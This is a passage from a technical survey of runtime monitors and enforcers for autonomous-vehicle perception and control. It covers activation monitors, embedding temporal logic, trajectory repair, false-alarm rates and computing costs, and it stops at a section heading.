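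The study is still good evidence that activations contain information missing from the outputs. Yatbaz and colleagues compared monitors by the probability that a randomly chosen error frame receives a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen frame without an error. Guessing gives 0.5. Their best monitor reached 0.704, and a version limited to one frame reached 0.686. A monitor that treated low detector confidence as a warning scored 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and more objects that the detector reports confidently.

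The monitor can't identify which object the detector missed, because its statistics don't preserve positions. It could predict errors half a second ahead about as well as it could detect current ones, but this may be because many misses last for several frames. The researchers tested only one detector on one dataset, and they recommend using the monitor as one source of evidence among several rather than as an alarm by itself.

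### Input, internal and output monitoring

Schotschneider and colleagues compare monitors that observe inputs, internal representations and outputs. More ticks in their table indicate a closer link between an approach and a type of problem:

| What the monitor observes | Errors on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| internal representations | ✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓ |
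| outputs | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |

"Deliberate attacks" are images that someone has altered to mislead the network, for example with a printed patch. Internal monitoring has the most ticks in every column, but the survey gives no criteria for assigning them. They are based on a review of 16 published methods, which researchers tested on different networks, datasets and tasks. The ticks therefore don't show that an internal monitor would outperform an output monitor on the same car.

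The methods in the survey partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. Seven of the 16 read the monitored network's activations. Five of those look for unfamiliar inputs or new classes, one looks for corrupted data, and one, the 2024 lidar monitor, is the only method of the 16 that looks for missed objects. The output monitors mostly examine confidence scores or compare several outputs, and none checks bounding boxes against temporal-logic policies.

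The survey's text is more cautious than its table. Input monitors work well for obvious anomalies but less well for subtle ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Internal monitors can reveal more about the cause of an error but often need more computing power. Output monitors are simple to attach, but a network can be confident in a wrong output. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk and recommend combining monitors.

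### Temporal policies over embeddings

Activation monitors usually judge whether a scene is familiar, while temporal policies describe what should happen over time. Embedding temporal logic, the language by Kapoor and colleagues introduced earlier, combines a network's internal representation with temporal operators. The engineer chooses reference images of a situation, such as a robot's gripper not holding an object, and a network called an encoder converts each into an embedding. During operation, the monitor measures the distance from the current embedding $z$ to the nearest reference embedding in the set $Z$:

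$$\delta(z)=\min_{g\in Z}\|z-g\|.$$

The condition "the gripper is not holding an object" counts as true if $\delta(z)$ is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Engineers can combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until".

In one example, the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The first three distances are below the threshold, but the fourth is above it because the gripper has grasped the object. The fourth frame therefore violates the policy "the gripper never holds an object".

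The threshold has to come from labelled recordings. One option is to choose the value that best balances missed events against false reports. The other is conformal calibration, which sets the threshold high enough to recognise true events with a chosen probability. In a simulation of a simple vehicle steering towards goals, conformal calibration raised the share of true events that the monitor recognised from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of reported events that were real from 87% to 79%.

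Kapoor and colleagues summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which combines these two shares and is 1 for a perfect monitor. In the vehicle simulation, scores were 0.80 to 0.85 for reaching or avoiding places. Across three simulated robot-arm tasks, the average was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the best existing method they tested. The score for sorting blocks was only 0.593.

On five recorded tasks performed by real robots, the new monitor averaged 0.813, while a small vision-language model asked whether each step was complete scored 0.390. The monitor found the correct order of steps in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, different steps had similar embeddings, so the monitor couldn't separate them.

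The same difficulty could be severe on a road. A distant pedestrian occupies a small part of the image, so two pictures of the same street, one with the pedestrian and one without, may have closer embeddings than pictures of pedestrians in two different streets. The engineer could embed smaller regions, but the monitor would then need a way to choose them. The encoder can also be a separate network from the driving system. The monitor then doesn't need access to the detector's internals, but its assessment of the image doesn't show how the detector processed it.

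### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A child in a dinosaur costume may produce activations unlike any from training, and the detector may still correctly report a pedestrian. An activation monitor would then raise a false alarm. A missed alarm is more dangerous. The detector may miss a person in dark clothing at night, and the monitor may raise no alarm because the training data contain many such people. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish detecting new kinds of input from predicting failures on known kinds, and design their boxes only for the first.

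TRIM learns directly from examples of missed objects, but it needs labels for those examples and still raises many false alarms. Neither approach replaces rules that check the network's outputs. A black-box monitor can detect an error when a pedestrian's track changes to a car, without checking whether the scene is familiar. But if the detector never reports the pedestrian, unusual activations may be the only evidence of the miss from the network.

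Developers can also use unfamiliar activations after the drive. Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2018 that frequent alarms could indicate that road conditions now differ from those in the training data. False alarms matter less for this purpose, because a person can review the recorded images before anyone changes the network.

Retraining the network makes the monitor out of date. Engineers can rebuild the boxes by running the training images through the new network once. For TRIM, they must also run the new detector on labelled scenes, find its misses and retrain the monitor, because the old examples are of mistakes the new detector may no longer make. For embedding temporal logic, a new encoder requires new reference embeddings and thresholds. In each case, engineers must also measure the false-alarm rate again.

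## What should the vehicle do when a policy is violated?

An alarm doesn't make the road safer until the vehicle or its driver responds to it. The possible responses differ in how much time they allow and what information they need:

| Response | Time available | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log the violation | no deadline | the frames before and after it |
| Warn a driver | a few seconds for the driver to react | where the hazard might be |
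| Discard the output | the same tick | which entry in the list is wrong |
| Substitute another output | the same tick | a value that satisfies the policy and is safe to act on |
| Slow down | enough distance to brake | the car's speed and the traffic behind it |
| Hand control to a simpler controller | one tick to switch, then time for the manoeuvre | inputs that don't depend on the faulty output |

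Logging the violation helps engineers after the drive but doesn't protect anyone during it. Warning the driver is often too slow. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a two-second reaction time, and braking at 5 m/s² takes another 19 metres.

Discarding a suspicious object can be dangerous. In the earlier example of the child behind the parked van, it would remove a real child from the planner's list. Slowing down is a more natural default because it doesn't require identifying the error.

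### Editing values within the tick

Runtime enforcement substitutes outputs automatically, using a program called an enforcer that sits between a component and its surroundings. In each tick, the enforcer checks the inputs, passes them to the component, checks the component's outputs, and changes any value that would violate the policy. Srinivas Pinisetty, Partha Roop and their co-authors developed such enforcers for synchronous systems in 2017, with policies written as a variant of discrete timed automata. When a bad value would move an ordinary monitor to a "violation" location, an enforcer replaces the value with one that keeps the automaton out of that location.

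Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, set four conditions for an enforcer:

- **Soundness:** the values it releases satisfy the policy.
- **Transparency:** it leaves a value unchanged if that value would satisfy the policy.
- **Instantaneity:** it responds in the same tick, without waiting for future inputs.
- **Monotonicity:** it can't take back a value it has already released.

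Some policies have no enforcer, because a situation can arise in which every available command leads to a violation. Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres behind the car in front, which is travelling at a steady 50 km/h. The car behind is travelling at 120 km/h and can brake at up to 6 m/s². Even at full braking, it will close the gap by 31.5 metres before the speeds match, so if the gap is 30 metres, no command can prevent a violation. An enforcer has to start braking while the gap is still at least 41.5 metres.

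Sarwar and colleagues' formal test for whether an enforcer exists doesn't exclude this case. It requires that from every state that complies with the policy, some command leads to another complying state. But it checks compliance only at the instant of the command, and their definition counts "continue as before" as a command. At 30 metres, continuing as before leaves the car 30 metres away at that instant, so the test is satisfied. A stricter test would require each command to lead to a state from which the car can keep complying.

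### Acting between ticks

The 2026 work extends enforcement to hybrid automata, whose locations contain equations for quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. An enforcer based on a VDTA acts only at ticks, but one based on a hybrid automaton can calculate when the car will reach a limit between two ticks and insert a command at that moment.

Sarwar and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated cruise control with one tick per second and a deliberately faulty controller. The car starts 95 metres behind another and must keep a gap of more than 10 metres. The automaton allows acceleration only when the gap exceeds 100 metres. The enforcer intervened as follows:

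| Time | Gap | Controller's command | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | accelerate | holds the command back |
| 1.29 s | 100.0 m | none | releases the delayed command |
| 5.22 s | 100.0 m | none | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | accelerate | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 70.0 m | none | inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds the gap was still 55.6 metres. Without the enforcer, the same commands eventually brought it below 10.

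The delay at one second wasn't necessary for safety, because the car was still moving more slowly than the car ahead. Transparency protects only commands that the automaton allows, so an overly strict automaton causes unnecessary interventions. The demonstration also assumes that the enforcer receives the exact distance and speed. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors to future work, but a distance estimated by a perception network is always noisy.

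### Switching between controllers

A supervisor can choose a different controller instead of editing the current one's output. In the racing-car trials described earlier, Pearce and colleagues used a manager program to select among groups of controllers that engineers had already verified, with one group each for normal driving, cautious driving and stopping. At each tick, the manager checked which groups satisfied their policies and forwarded the output of one that did.

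With one car and two pedestrians, the manager selected normal driving 83% of the time, cautious driving 14% and stopping 3%. Cautious driving let the car react to most obstacles without stopping.

Switching also requires care with controllers that store information from earlier ticks. The distance-keeping controller could store misleading values if it received readings from an empty road, so the manager freezes it until there is something ahead to follow.

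The manager works only if every situation has at least one suitable group. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must therefore identify all operating modes in advance. For a car with a perception network, the simpler controller also needs its own source of information, such as the racing car's lidar. If it relied on the detector's list, it would drive towards a missed pedestrian just as the original controller would.

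### A cautious label in place of the true one

A program can calculate a safe braking command from the policy, the distance and the speed. The policy contains no information about what the camera photographed, so an enforcer for labels can't calculate an image's true label this way and can only substitute a cautious label.

Suppose the policy requires any object labelled as a pedestrian to keep that label, and the detector's label for one track flickers:

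| Frame | Detector's label | Enforcer's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian, 0.91 | pedestrian |
| 2 | post, 0.58 | pedestrian |
| 3 | pedestrian, 0.84 | pedestrian |
| 4 | post, 0.66 | pedestrian |
| 5 | post, 0.71 | pedestrian |

The enforcer has corrected three errors if the object is a person, but has replaced three correct labels with wrong ones if it is a post. Transparency doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the enforcer to leave labels unchanged when they satisfy the policy, even if they are false. An engineer can still justify the substitution by its consequences, since slowing down for a post delays the vehicle by a few seconds, while driving into a pedestrian could kill someone.

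The policy must treat the labels "pedestrian" and "post" differently. If it prohibited every change of class and the detector first labelled a pedestrian "post", the enforcer would have to keep that label even after the detector corrected it. A safer policy allows a change from "post" to "pedestrian" at once, but allows the reverse only after, say, ten successive frames labelled "post". If the policy never allowed the reverse, a car that stopped at a crossing for a post mislabelled as a pedestrian could wait there indefinitely.

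For some pairs of classes, neither label is always more cautious. A cyclist can reach the car's lane sooner than a pedestrian, but a pedestrian can turn more sharply. The enforcer could send both labels so that the planner can avoid both predicted paths, but the planner would have to accept more than one label per object.

If a pedestrian disappears from the list, the enforcer can put the last box back. But someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could have moved 1.5 metres after one second, so the enforcer should also enlarge the area that the planner avoids. If the detector never reported the pedestrian, the enforcer has no earlier box to restore.

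### Repairing a planned trajectory

A vehicle can also enforce policies later in the pipeline, on the planned trajectory. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt et al., 2024) places an enforcer between the planning and control modules of Apollo 6.0 and 7.0. Its policies are Chinese traffic laws, written in a language based on signal temporal logic.

For each plan, REDriver calculates the robustness of the relevant law. If this is at or below a threshold $\theta$, REDriver repairs the plan in three steps:

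1. It finds the earliest waypoint at which the robustness reaches the threshold.
2. It calculates how strongly each quantity at that waypoint, such as speed or position, affects the robustness.
3. It changes the quantity that has the strongest effect and that the car can control.

In one example, an amber light is about to turn red, and the plan places the car 8.15 metres from the stop line after six seconds. The law applies within two metres of the line, so the robustness is $8.15-2=6.15$. This is below the threshold of 10, so REDriver moves the waypoint back 7.7 metres, which raises the robustness there to 13.85.

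This repair doesn't make the whole plan lawful. The next waypoint, at eight seconds, is still beyond the stop line when the light is red. The car would also have to average 8.3 metres per second between the two waypoints, although the plan lists speeds of 5.1 and 3.9. REDriver has no model of how speed and position depend on each other, because it treats the planner as a black box. It relies on the planner to issue new plans several times a second, and it can repair each one.

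Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in the LGSVL simulator, in scenarios chosen because Apollo often broke the law in them. At three junctions, they ran Apollo 7.0 with and without REDriver 100 times per setting. The first four columns of numbers give the runs that obeyed the traffic-light law:

| Junction | Apollo alone | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=0.6$ | $\theta=1.0$ | Plans changed, $\theta=0.6$ | Plans changed, $\theta=1.0$ |
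|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 80 | 6% | 17% |
| single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 35 | 3% | 43% |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 | 8% | 52% |

REDriver sometimes acted too late with a robustness threshold of 0, but a threshold of 1.0 made it change many lawful plans, because lawful plans often have a robustness of 1. At the T-junction, heavy traffic often triggered Apollo's own stop command, which overrides the planned trajectory, so some of REDriver's repairs had no effect.

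These results measure compliance with traffic law, not collisions. At the double-lined and single-direction junctions, Apollo broke the law by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver made it drive on. At the double-lined junction, this cut the average journey from 71 to 45 seconds at $\theta=0.6$. Sun and colleagues assume the sensor data are accurate. If the detector missed a pedestrian on the crossing, Apollo's hesitation might prevent a collision, and REDriver's repair would make one more likely.

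### The cost of false alarms

A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. At a rate of one false alarm per thousand frames, the car would have 108 false alarms an hour, or about one every 33 seconds. If a real error violated the policy once an hour, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

Braking at every alarm would be uncomfortable and could cause accidents. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) note in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that, in road tests, other cars have often hit some autonomous vehicles from behind after they braked hard. The lidar-based monitor in their simulation raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, that is 144 to 360 frames an hour. They counted any alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false, so some of these may have been early warnings.

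Engineers can filter alarms by requiring several violations in a row. At 30 frames per second, if false alarms occurred independently in one frame per thousand, two in a row would happen about once every nine hours, and three in a row about once every 9,000 hours. Each additional frame delays a true alarm by a thirtieth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.46 metres.

False alarms are rarely independent, because whatever causes one, such as a van hiding a pedestrian, usually lasts for several frames. If the 108 false alarms came in blocks of ten, there would be about 11 blocks an hour, and a filter requiring three alarms in a row would remove none of them. The filter can also suppress genuine alarms. If a track changes from pedestrian to post and stays that way, a policy that compares successive frames is violated only once, so the filter would remove the alarm.

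The racing car's policy responds to the first alarm, without delaying its response to true alarms, and returns the car to normal driving only after six clear readings in a row. At 30 frames per second, 108 isolated false alarms in an hour would keep the car in a more cautious mode for about 22 seconds.

This is tolerable if the cautious mode is mild. The car could brake gently at the first alarm and firmly only if the violation continues for three frames. Gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second reduces the speed by 0.9 km/h, which most passengers would barely notice.

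### When the driving network improves

An enforcer's soundness doesn't depend on which controller it supervises, so engineers can upgrade the controller without making the enforcer unsound. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* recommends upgrading only the controller in industrial plants and leaving the enforcer unchanged. But the share of accidents that a monitor prevents can depend on the controller, as Terrosi and colleagues showed in the driving simulator CARLA. Verifying a vehicle's monitor once may therefore not be enough if engineers keep improving the network it supervises.

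They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions of it at successive stages. A separate monitor, which used lidar and no machine learning, could trigger emergency braking. Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same drives with the monitor and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before each crash. Results for the second and fifth versions included:

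| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| standard | fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| twice as many vehicles | second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| twice as many vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither used the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Further training had reduced the total number of hazards but left a larger share that the monitor couldn't handle.

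For example, suppose a network causes 80 hazards that the monitor can stop and 20 that it can't, so 20 crashes occur. After training, it causes 20 that the monitor can stop and 25 that it can't. Total hazards have fallen from 100 to 45, but crashes have risen from 20 to 25.

Averaged over all traffic levels, the fifth version crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the monitor. Engineers who assumed the monitor was still as effective as with the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

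The simulated car was far less safe than a real product, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to real vehicles. All five versions came from a single training process, so the study shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. The monitor prevented more than half of the crashes with every version, but the replay method didn't allow false alarms to cause crashes, so the benefit may be overstated.

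Retraining a detector could have a similar effect on a black-box monitor. If the new network's labels no longer flicker but it still misses some pedestrians entirely, a consistency policy will catch a smaller share of its errors. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network, which takes much more work than testing each separately.

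## How much time and memory does a monitor add?

A monitor runs on the same computer as the detector, the tracker and the planner, so it uses processor time and memory that they also need. It also takes time to reach a verdict. For a policy with a horizon of $h$ frames and a camera that takes $f$ frames per second, the delay between an object list and the verdict on it is

$$D=t_{\text{message}}+t_{\text{queue}}+t_{\text{compute}}+\frac{h}{f}.$$

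The list takes $t_{\text{message}}$ to reach the monitor, which may need $t_{\text{queue}}$ to finish earlier frames and then $t_{\text{compute}}$ to evaluate the formula. If the formula has a horizon of five frames, waiting for them at ten frames per second adds half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres. The car travels less than a centimetre during a computing time of 0.6 milliseconds. The wording of a policy, which sets the horizon, can therefore affect the delay far more than the speed of the program that checks it does.

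### Waiting for future frames

RTAMT is a library that builds monitors from signal temporal logic formulas and connects them to ROS. As Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) explain in *RTAMT*, a monitor can calculate a formula's horizon, which is how far into the future it needs data, from the formula's parts. A comparison such as "the speed is below 20" has a horizon of zero. When "and" or "or" joins two parts, the result takes the longer of their horizons. An operator with a deadline, such as "eventually within two seconds", adds its deadline to the horizon of the condition it applies to. If the speed must fall below 20 within two seconds and then stay there for three, the horizon is five seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres.

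RTAMT translates such formulas into equivalent ones about the past. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, every request must receive a response within five time steps. The translated formula is true if there was no request exactly five steps ago, or if there has been a response since. The monitor can evaluate this from stored values, but it still gives its verdict on each request five steps later.

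The translation makes a formula usable online but, unlike the hand-written rewrite of the cyclist policy, doesn't bring any alarm forward.

### Computing time per frame

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured PerceMon's computing time for the policies on consistent detection and overlapping boxes. The averages for each new frame, in microseconds, were:

| Average number of objects | Consistent detection | Overlapping boxes |
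|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 |
| 10 | 540 | 630 |

At 30 frames per second, a camera leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. A policy that takes 630 microseconds uses about 2% of that, so a car could easily run several.

The growth in the times is harder to interpret. Both formulas range over pairs of objects, one from the current frame and one from the previous frame, so with $n$ objects in each frame there are up to $n^2$ pairs to check. From 2 to 5 objects, the number of pairs rises about sixfold, but the times only double or triple. From 5 to 10 objects, the number of pairs quadruples, but the times rise 39-fold and 27-fold. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not explain this jump, name the hardware, or report how much the times varied from frame to frame.

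Without an explanation, engineers can't reliably use these figures to estimate the monitor's time on a busy street with 40 objects, so they would have to measure it. If the time for the overlap policy grew with the number of pairs, it would rise from 0.63 to about 10 milliseconds. If it rose 27-fold with each doubling of objects, as it did between 5 and 10, it would reach about 470 milliseconds, or 14 frames.

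### What makes a formula expensive

Hekmatnejad and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how the running time of their spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) monitor grows:

$$O\big(n^{k}\times v\times |\varphi|\times m^2\times K\times c\big).$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of objects in a frame, $k$ the number of object variables in use at once, $v$ the number of stored times, $|\varphi|$ the length of the formula and $m$ the number of frames. $K$ is the amount of computation an operation on image regions takes, and $c$ is the largest number of frames that a time limit in the formula covers. $O$ describes growth and leaves out constant factors.

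The term $n^k$ comes from nested quantifiers. A formula with three object variables has up to $5^3=125$ combinations to check when there are five objects, and $40^3=64{,}000$ when there are 40. The researchers tested this with the policy that a confidently detected object may disappear only if another object is hiding it. The formula uses three object variables, so doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by eight. For recordings of 25 frames, they measured:

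| Most objects in a frame | Time for the whole recording | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 s | |
| 10 | 0.441 s | 7.4-fold |
| 20 | 2.419 s | 5.5-fold |
| 40 | 20.027 s | 8.3-fold |

The tests ran on an Intel Core i7-8550U processor with 16 GB of memory. At ten frames per second, 25 frames cover 2.5 seconds of driving, so with 40 objects the check took eight times as long as the driving it covered. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest checking the combinations in parallel. Even if the work were divided perfectly among cores, doubling the number of objects would require eight times as many cores to finish in the same time.

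The offline program processes the whole recording, while checking this policy requires only two neighbouring frames, so dividing these times by 25 would not give an online monitor's time per frame. The researchers conclude that online monitoring is practical for policies that cover short, limited periods.

The term $m^2$ arises when a formula stores a frame and then compares it with all later ones. One formula with two object variables, a stored time and no operations on regions took 2.76 seconds for 100 frames and 11.31 seconds for 200, about four times as long. A formula with one object variable and no stored time took 0.008 seconds for 200 frames.

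Two ways of writing the same requirement can take very different amounts of time to check. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' examples requires every object to stay in the same place relative to the car, so that its bounding box never changes. Their first formula stores each object's box and compares it with the object's box in every later frame. The second computes the area that the box covers in every later frame and the area it covers in at least one, then checks that the two are equal. On 200 frames with up to 24 objects, the first formula took 63.52 seconds to check, about 360 times as long as the second, which took 0.176 seconds.

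### The cost of combining boxes

Operations on regions add to the monitor's time and memory use because combining boxes doesn't always produce a box. The area two overlapping boxes share is a rectangle, which takes four numbers to store, but the area they cover together usually isn't, so a simple program stores it as a list of pieces. Intersecting two regions of three boxes each may produce $3\times3=9$ pieces, and intersecting the result with a third such region may produce 27.

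To find the area a box covers in every frame, a monitor only takes intersections, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the recording and its working memory stays constant. To find the area the box covers in at least one frame, the monitor has to accumulate pieces of area. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found that when a formula nests two of these "at least one frame" operators, time and memory can grow with the cube of the number of frames.

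The researchers limit this growth by merging pieces after each operation. Another option is a quadtree, which divides the image into quarters, then divides the quarters again where necessary. The resources an operation needs then depend on the number of cells instead of the number of pieces, but there can be many cells. A 512 by 512 grid has 262,144 cells, and a three-dimensional grid with the same resolution has 134 million.

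Engineers can often avoid such operations. To test whether one object might be hiding another, Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote one formula that computes the overlap between the objects' boxes and another that compares the distance between the boxes' centres with a fixed limit. On 200 frames, the overlap formula took 46.88 seconds and the distance formula took 33.69. They consider the distance formula less realistic, since two large vehicles can overlap even when their centres are far apart.

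### The fixed cost of an automaton

A VDTA does a limited amount of work at each tick, however long the drive lasts. The earlier automaton for a pedestrian at a crossing has at most four transitions from any location, so the monitor tests at most four guards per frame. The monitor needs four bits of memory to record the drive. Two bits store the automaton's current location, which is one of four. The other two store its clock, which can stop counting at 3 because no guard distinguishes between values above 2.

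The automaton still needs the highest pedestrian confidence in each frame. Finding it requires a pass through the detector's list, so the work grows in proportion to the number of objects. If each of 40 tracks had its own copy of the automaton, the monitor would test up to 160 guards per frame and store 160 bits, plus the track identities.

Some designers of policy languages accept similar limits to gain speed. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe spatial regular expressions, which use automata to search for patterns in a series of frames. The language can combine regions within a frame but omits quantifiers over objects so that it can run in real time. The researchers propose using it to find interesting parts of a long recording quickly, then checking only those parts with the more computationally demanding logic.

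### Memory and message traffic

A list of 40 objects takes only 1,120 bytes if each entry stores a class, a confidence, an identity and four coordinates as four-byte values. At 30 frames per second, the monitor receives about 34 kilobytes per second. A full probability distribution over classes would add to this. Copying uncompressed colour images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to the monitor would take 6.2 megabytes per image, or 187 megabytes per second, which is thousands of times as much traffic as the object list.

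The same difference applies to stored frames. The cyclist policy needs six frames of object lists, which take up less than 7 kilobytes. A policy that looks back ten seconds needs about 300 frames, or 336 kilobytes. Storing the images from those 300 frames as well, for example so that engineers could review a violation, would take almost 1.9 gigabytes.

The STPL monitor's working memory can take up more space than the frames it stores. For each part of a formula, the monitor keeps a table of results with one entry per combination of objects. With three object variables and 40 objects, each table has 64,000 entries.

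Activation monitors move more data. For a layer with 256 channels, each with 100 by 100 activations of four bytes, copying all the activations would take 10.2 megabytes per frame, more than the image itself. A monitor such as TRIM, which reduces each channel to five statistics, needs only about 5 kilobytes per frame from this layer if the program calculates the statistics where the activations are already stored. Comparing the statistics with stored boxes takes only simple arithmetic, but some other methods need more computation. Antonante and colleagues say that monitors that use knowledge of the monitored algorithm sometimes require a lot of computation.

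A monitor with its own neural network can be the most demanding kind. Suppose the detector needs 25 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame, and the monitor's network, which reads the camera images, needs 12. If they take turns on one graphics processor, they need 37 milliseconds per frame and cannot keep up with the camera. The engineer would have to use a second processor, a smaller network or fewer frames.

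### Running beside the driving software

The controller doesn't wait for a monitor like PerceMon, so the monitor adds work for the computer without directly delaying the steering and brakes. It can still delay them if it competes with the planner for a processor core or memory access.

A parallel monitor also has to keep up with the frame rate on average. If it needs 40 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds, it falls 6.7 milliseconds further behind with each frame. After ten seconds, its verdicts are two seconds late. Skipping frames would let it catch up, but a policy that allows two missed frames in a row would then allow a longer gap in time.

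An enforcer always adds its computing time to the car's reaction time, so its longest computing time matters more than its average. A delay of 0.6 milliseconds is negligible, but if the enforcer occasionally takes 50 milliseconds, the controller receives its input more than a frame late on those occasions.

### Average and worst-case times

Pearce and colleagues show how far apart the two can be in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*. They ran small neural networks a million times each on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer. One version used TensorFlow Lite, a common program for running networks on small devices. The other used Keras2C, their own tool, which converts a network into plain C code. The smaller network in the following table computes a simple logical function, and the larger one steers a model racing car:

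| Connections | Program | Average | Longest measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | TensorFlow Lite | 0.027 ms | 15.10 ms |
| 9 | Keras2C | 0.0023 ms | 0.06 ms |
| 24,320 | TensorFlow Lite | 0.096 ms | 2.269 ms |
| 24,320 | Keras2C | 0.98 ms | 1.401 ms |

For the racing car's network, TensorFlow Lite was about ten times faster than Keras2C on average, but its slowest run took 62% longer than Keras2C's slowest. For the tiny network, TensorFlow Lite's slowest run took about 560 times as long as its average run. Pearce and colleagues attribute the unexpected delays to optimisations for the average case. TensorFlow Lite also needs an operating system and cleans up unused memory in the background.

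Even a million runs can't establish a monitor's longest possible running time. At 30 frames per second, they cover a little over nine hours of driving. A delay that occurs once in two million frames would probably not appear in them, but it would occur about 54 times an hour across a fleet of 1,000 cars.

### Proving an upper limit

Worst-case timing analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time from its compiled code. A tool builds a graph of every path the program can take, works out how long the processor needs for each step, and finds the slowest path. This requires a limit on how often each loop can repeat, a processor whose timing the tool can predict, and a program that doesn't depend on an interpreter or a complicated operating system.

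Pearce and colleagues met these conditions by running their C code at 50 MHz on Patmos, a processor designed for such analysis. The racing car needs a steering command every 100 milliseconds, and at top speed it travels 24 centimetres in that time. The tool proved that the network never takes longer than 82.83 milliseconds.

This result depended on fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions using whole numbers. With floating-point arithmetic, the limit rose to 3,235 milliseconds because the time for each operation is hard to predict. The actual computation may be much faster, but the tool can no longer guarantee the 100-millisecond deadline. LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 60,000 parameters, had a limit of 752 milliseconds even with fixed-point arithmetic. Detectors for road scenes are usually far larger, so this method would be hard to apply to the network that the monitor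 supervises.

A monitor is a better candidate because a VDTA has a fixed number of guards and no loops that depend on the length of the drive. In the racing car, the network leaves about 17 milliseconds before the deadline, or roughly 860,000 processor cycles at 50 MHz, which is ample for a few comparisons. The overlap policy can also avoid floating-point arithmetic if the boxes have whole-number coordinates. The program can check that ten times the shared area is at least three times the area of the current box, instead of dividing the first area by the second and comparing the result with 0.3.

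Checking a formula with quantifiers means looping over the detected objects, so the monitor needs a maximum number of objects to limit its running time. With a maximum of 40, a formula with two object variables has at most 1,600 pairs to check. The engineer must reserve time for all of them, even if a typical frame has ten objects and therefore only 100 pairs. The engineer must also decide what happens when the detector reports more than 40 objects. The monitor could keep only the 40 nearest, but then it couldn't detect errors in the objects it discards.

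### Comparing published timings

Antonante and colleagues report that their fault monitors for Apollo typically take less than five milliseconds. The time depends on the method of inference and on whether it uses test results from one moment or two. In the following table, "two moments" means that the monitor also compares outputs from successive time steps:

| System | Workload | Time | Hardware |
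|---|---|---|---|
| PerceMon, overlap policy | one frame, 10 objects on average | 0.63 ms on average | not named |
| STPL monitor, hidden-object policy | recording of 25 frames, up to 20 objects | 2,419 ms in total | Intel Core i7-8550U |
| Fault monitor, simple rule | 18 tests at one moment | 0.10 ms on average | not named with the timings |
| Fault monitor, probabilistic | 18 tests at one moment | 0.79 ms on average | not named with the timings |
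| Fault monitor, probabilistic | two moments | 2.53 ms on average | not named with the timings |
| Fault monitor, fewest faults | two moments | 3.68 ms on average | not named with the timings |
| Fault monitor, 64-layer neural network | two moments | 24.56 ms on average | not named with the timings |
| Racing-car network, TensorFlow Lite | one steering command | 0.096 ms on average, 2.269 ms at most | Raspberry Pi 3B |
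| Racing-car network, Keras2C | one steering command | at most 82.83 ms, proven | Patmos at 50 MHz |

Antonante and colleagues give two running times for the probabilistic method using results from two moments, 3.8 milliseconds in the text and 2.53 in a table. Both are short compared with the 0.3 seconds between their tests. The 64-layer network is also fast enough for that interval, but at 30 frames per second it would take up about three quarters of the time available for each frame. The extra computation did not make it more accurate. With results from one moment, it identified faults correctly 87.6% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the probabilistic method, which was about 25 times faster.

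If the monitor tests every 0.3 seconds, it can't detect a fault that appears just after one test until the next. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 4.2 metres in that time. The published times are for the inference step, and before that step the monitor must match the objects in each pair of lists.

The monitors in the table do different jobs, so their times don't show which is fastest. PerceMon checks one formula against a new frame, the STPL monitor searches a recording, and the fault monitors explain test results. The steering networks aren't monitors, but they give an idea of the resources a small second network might need. The hardware and the kind of measurement also make a large difference. The racing car's network takes 0.096 milliseconds on average in one row and has a proven limit of 82.83 milliseconds in another.

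### Measuring the overhead in a car

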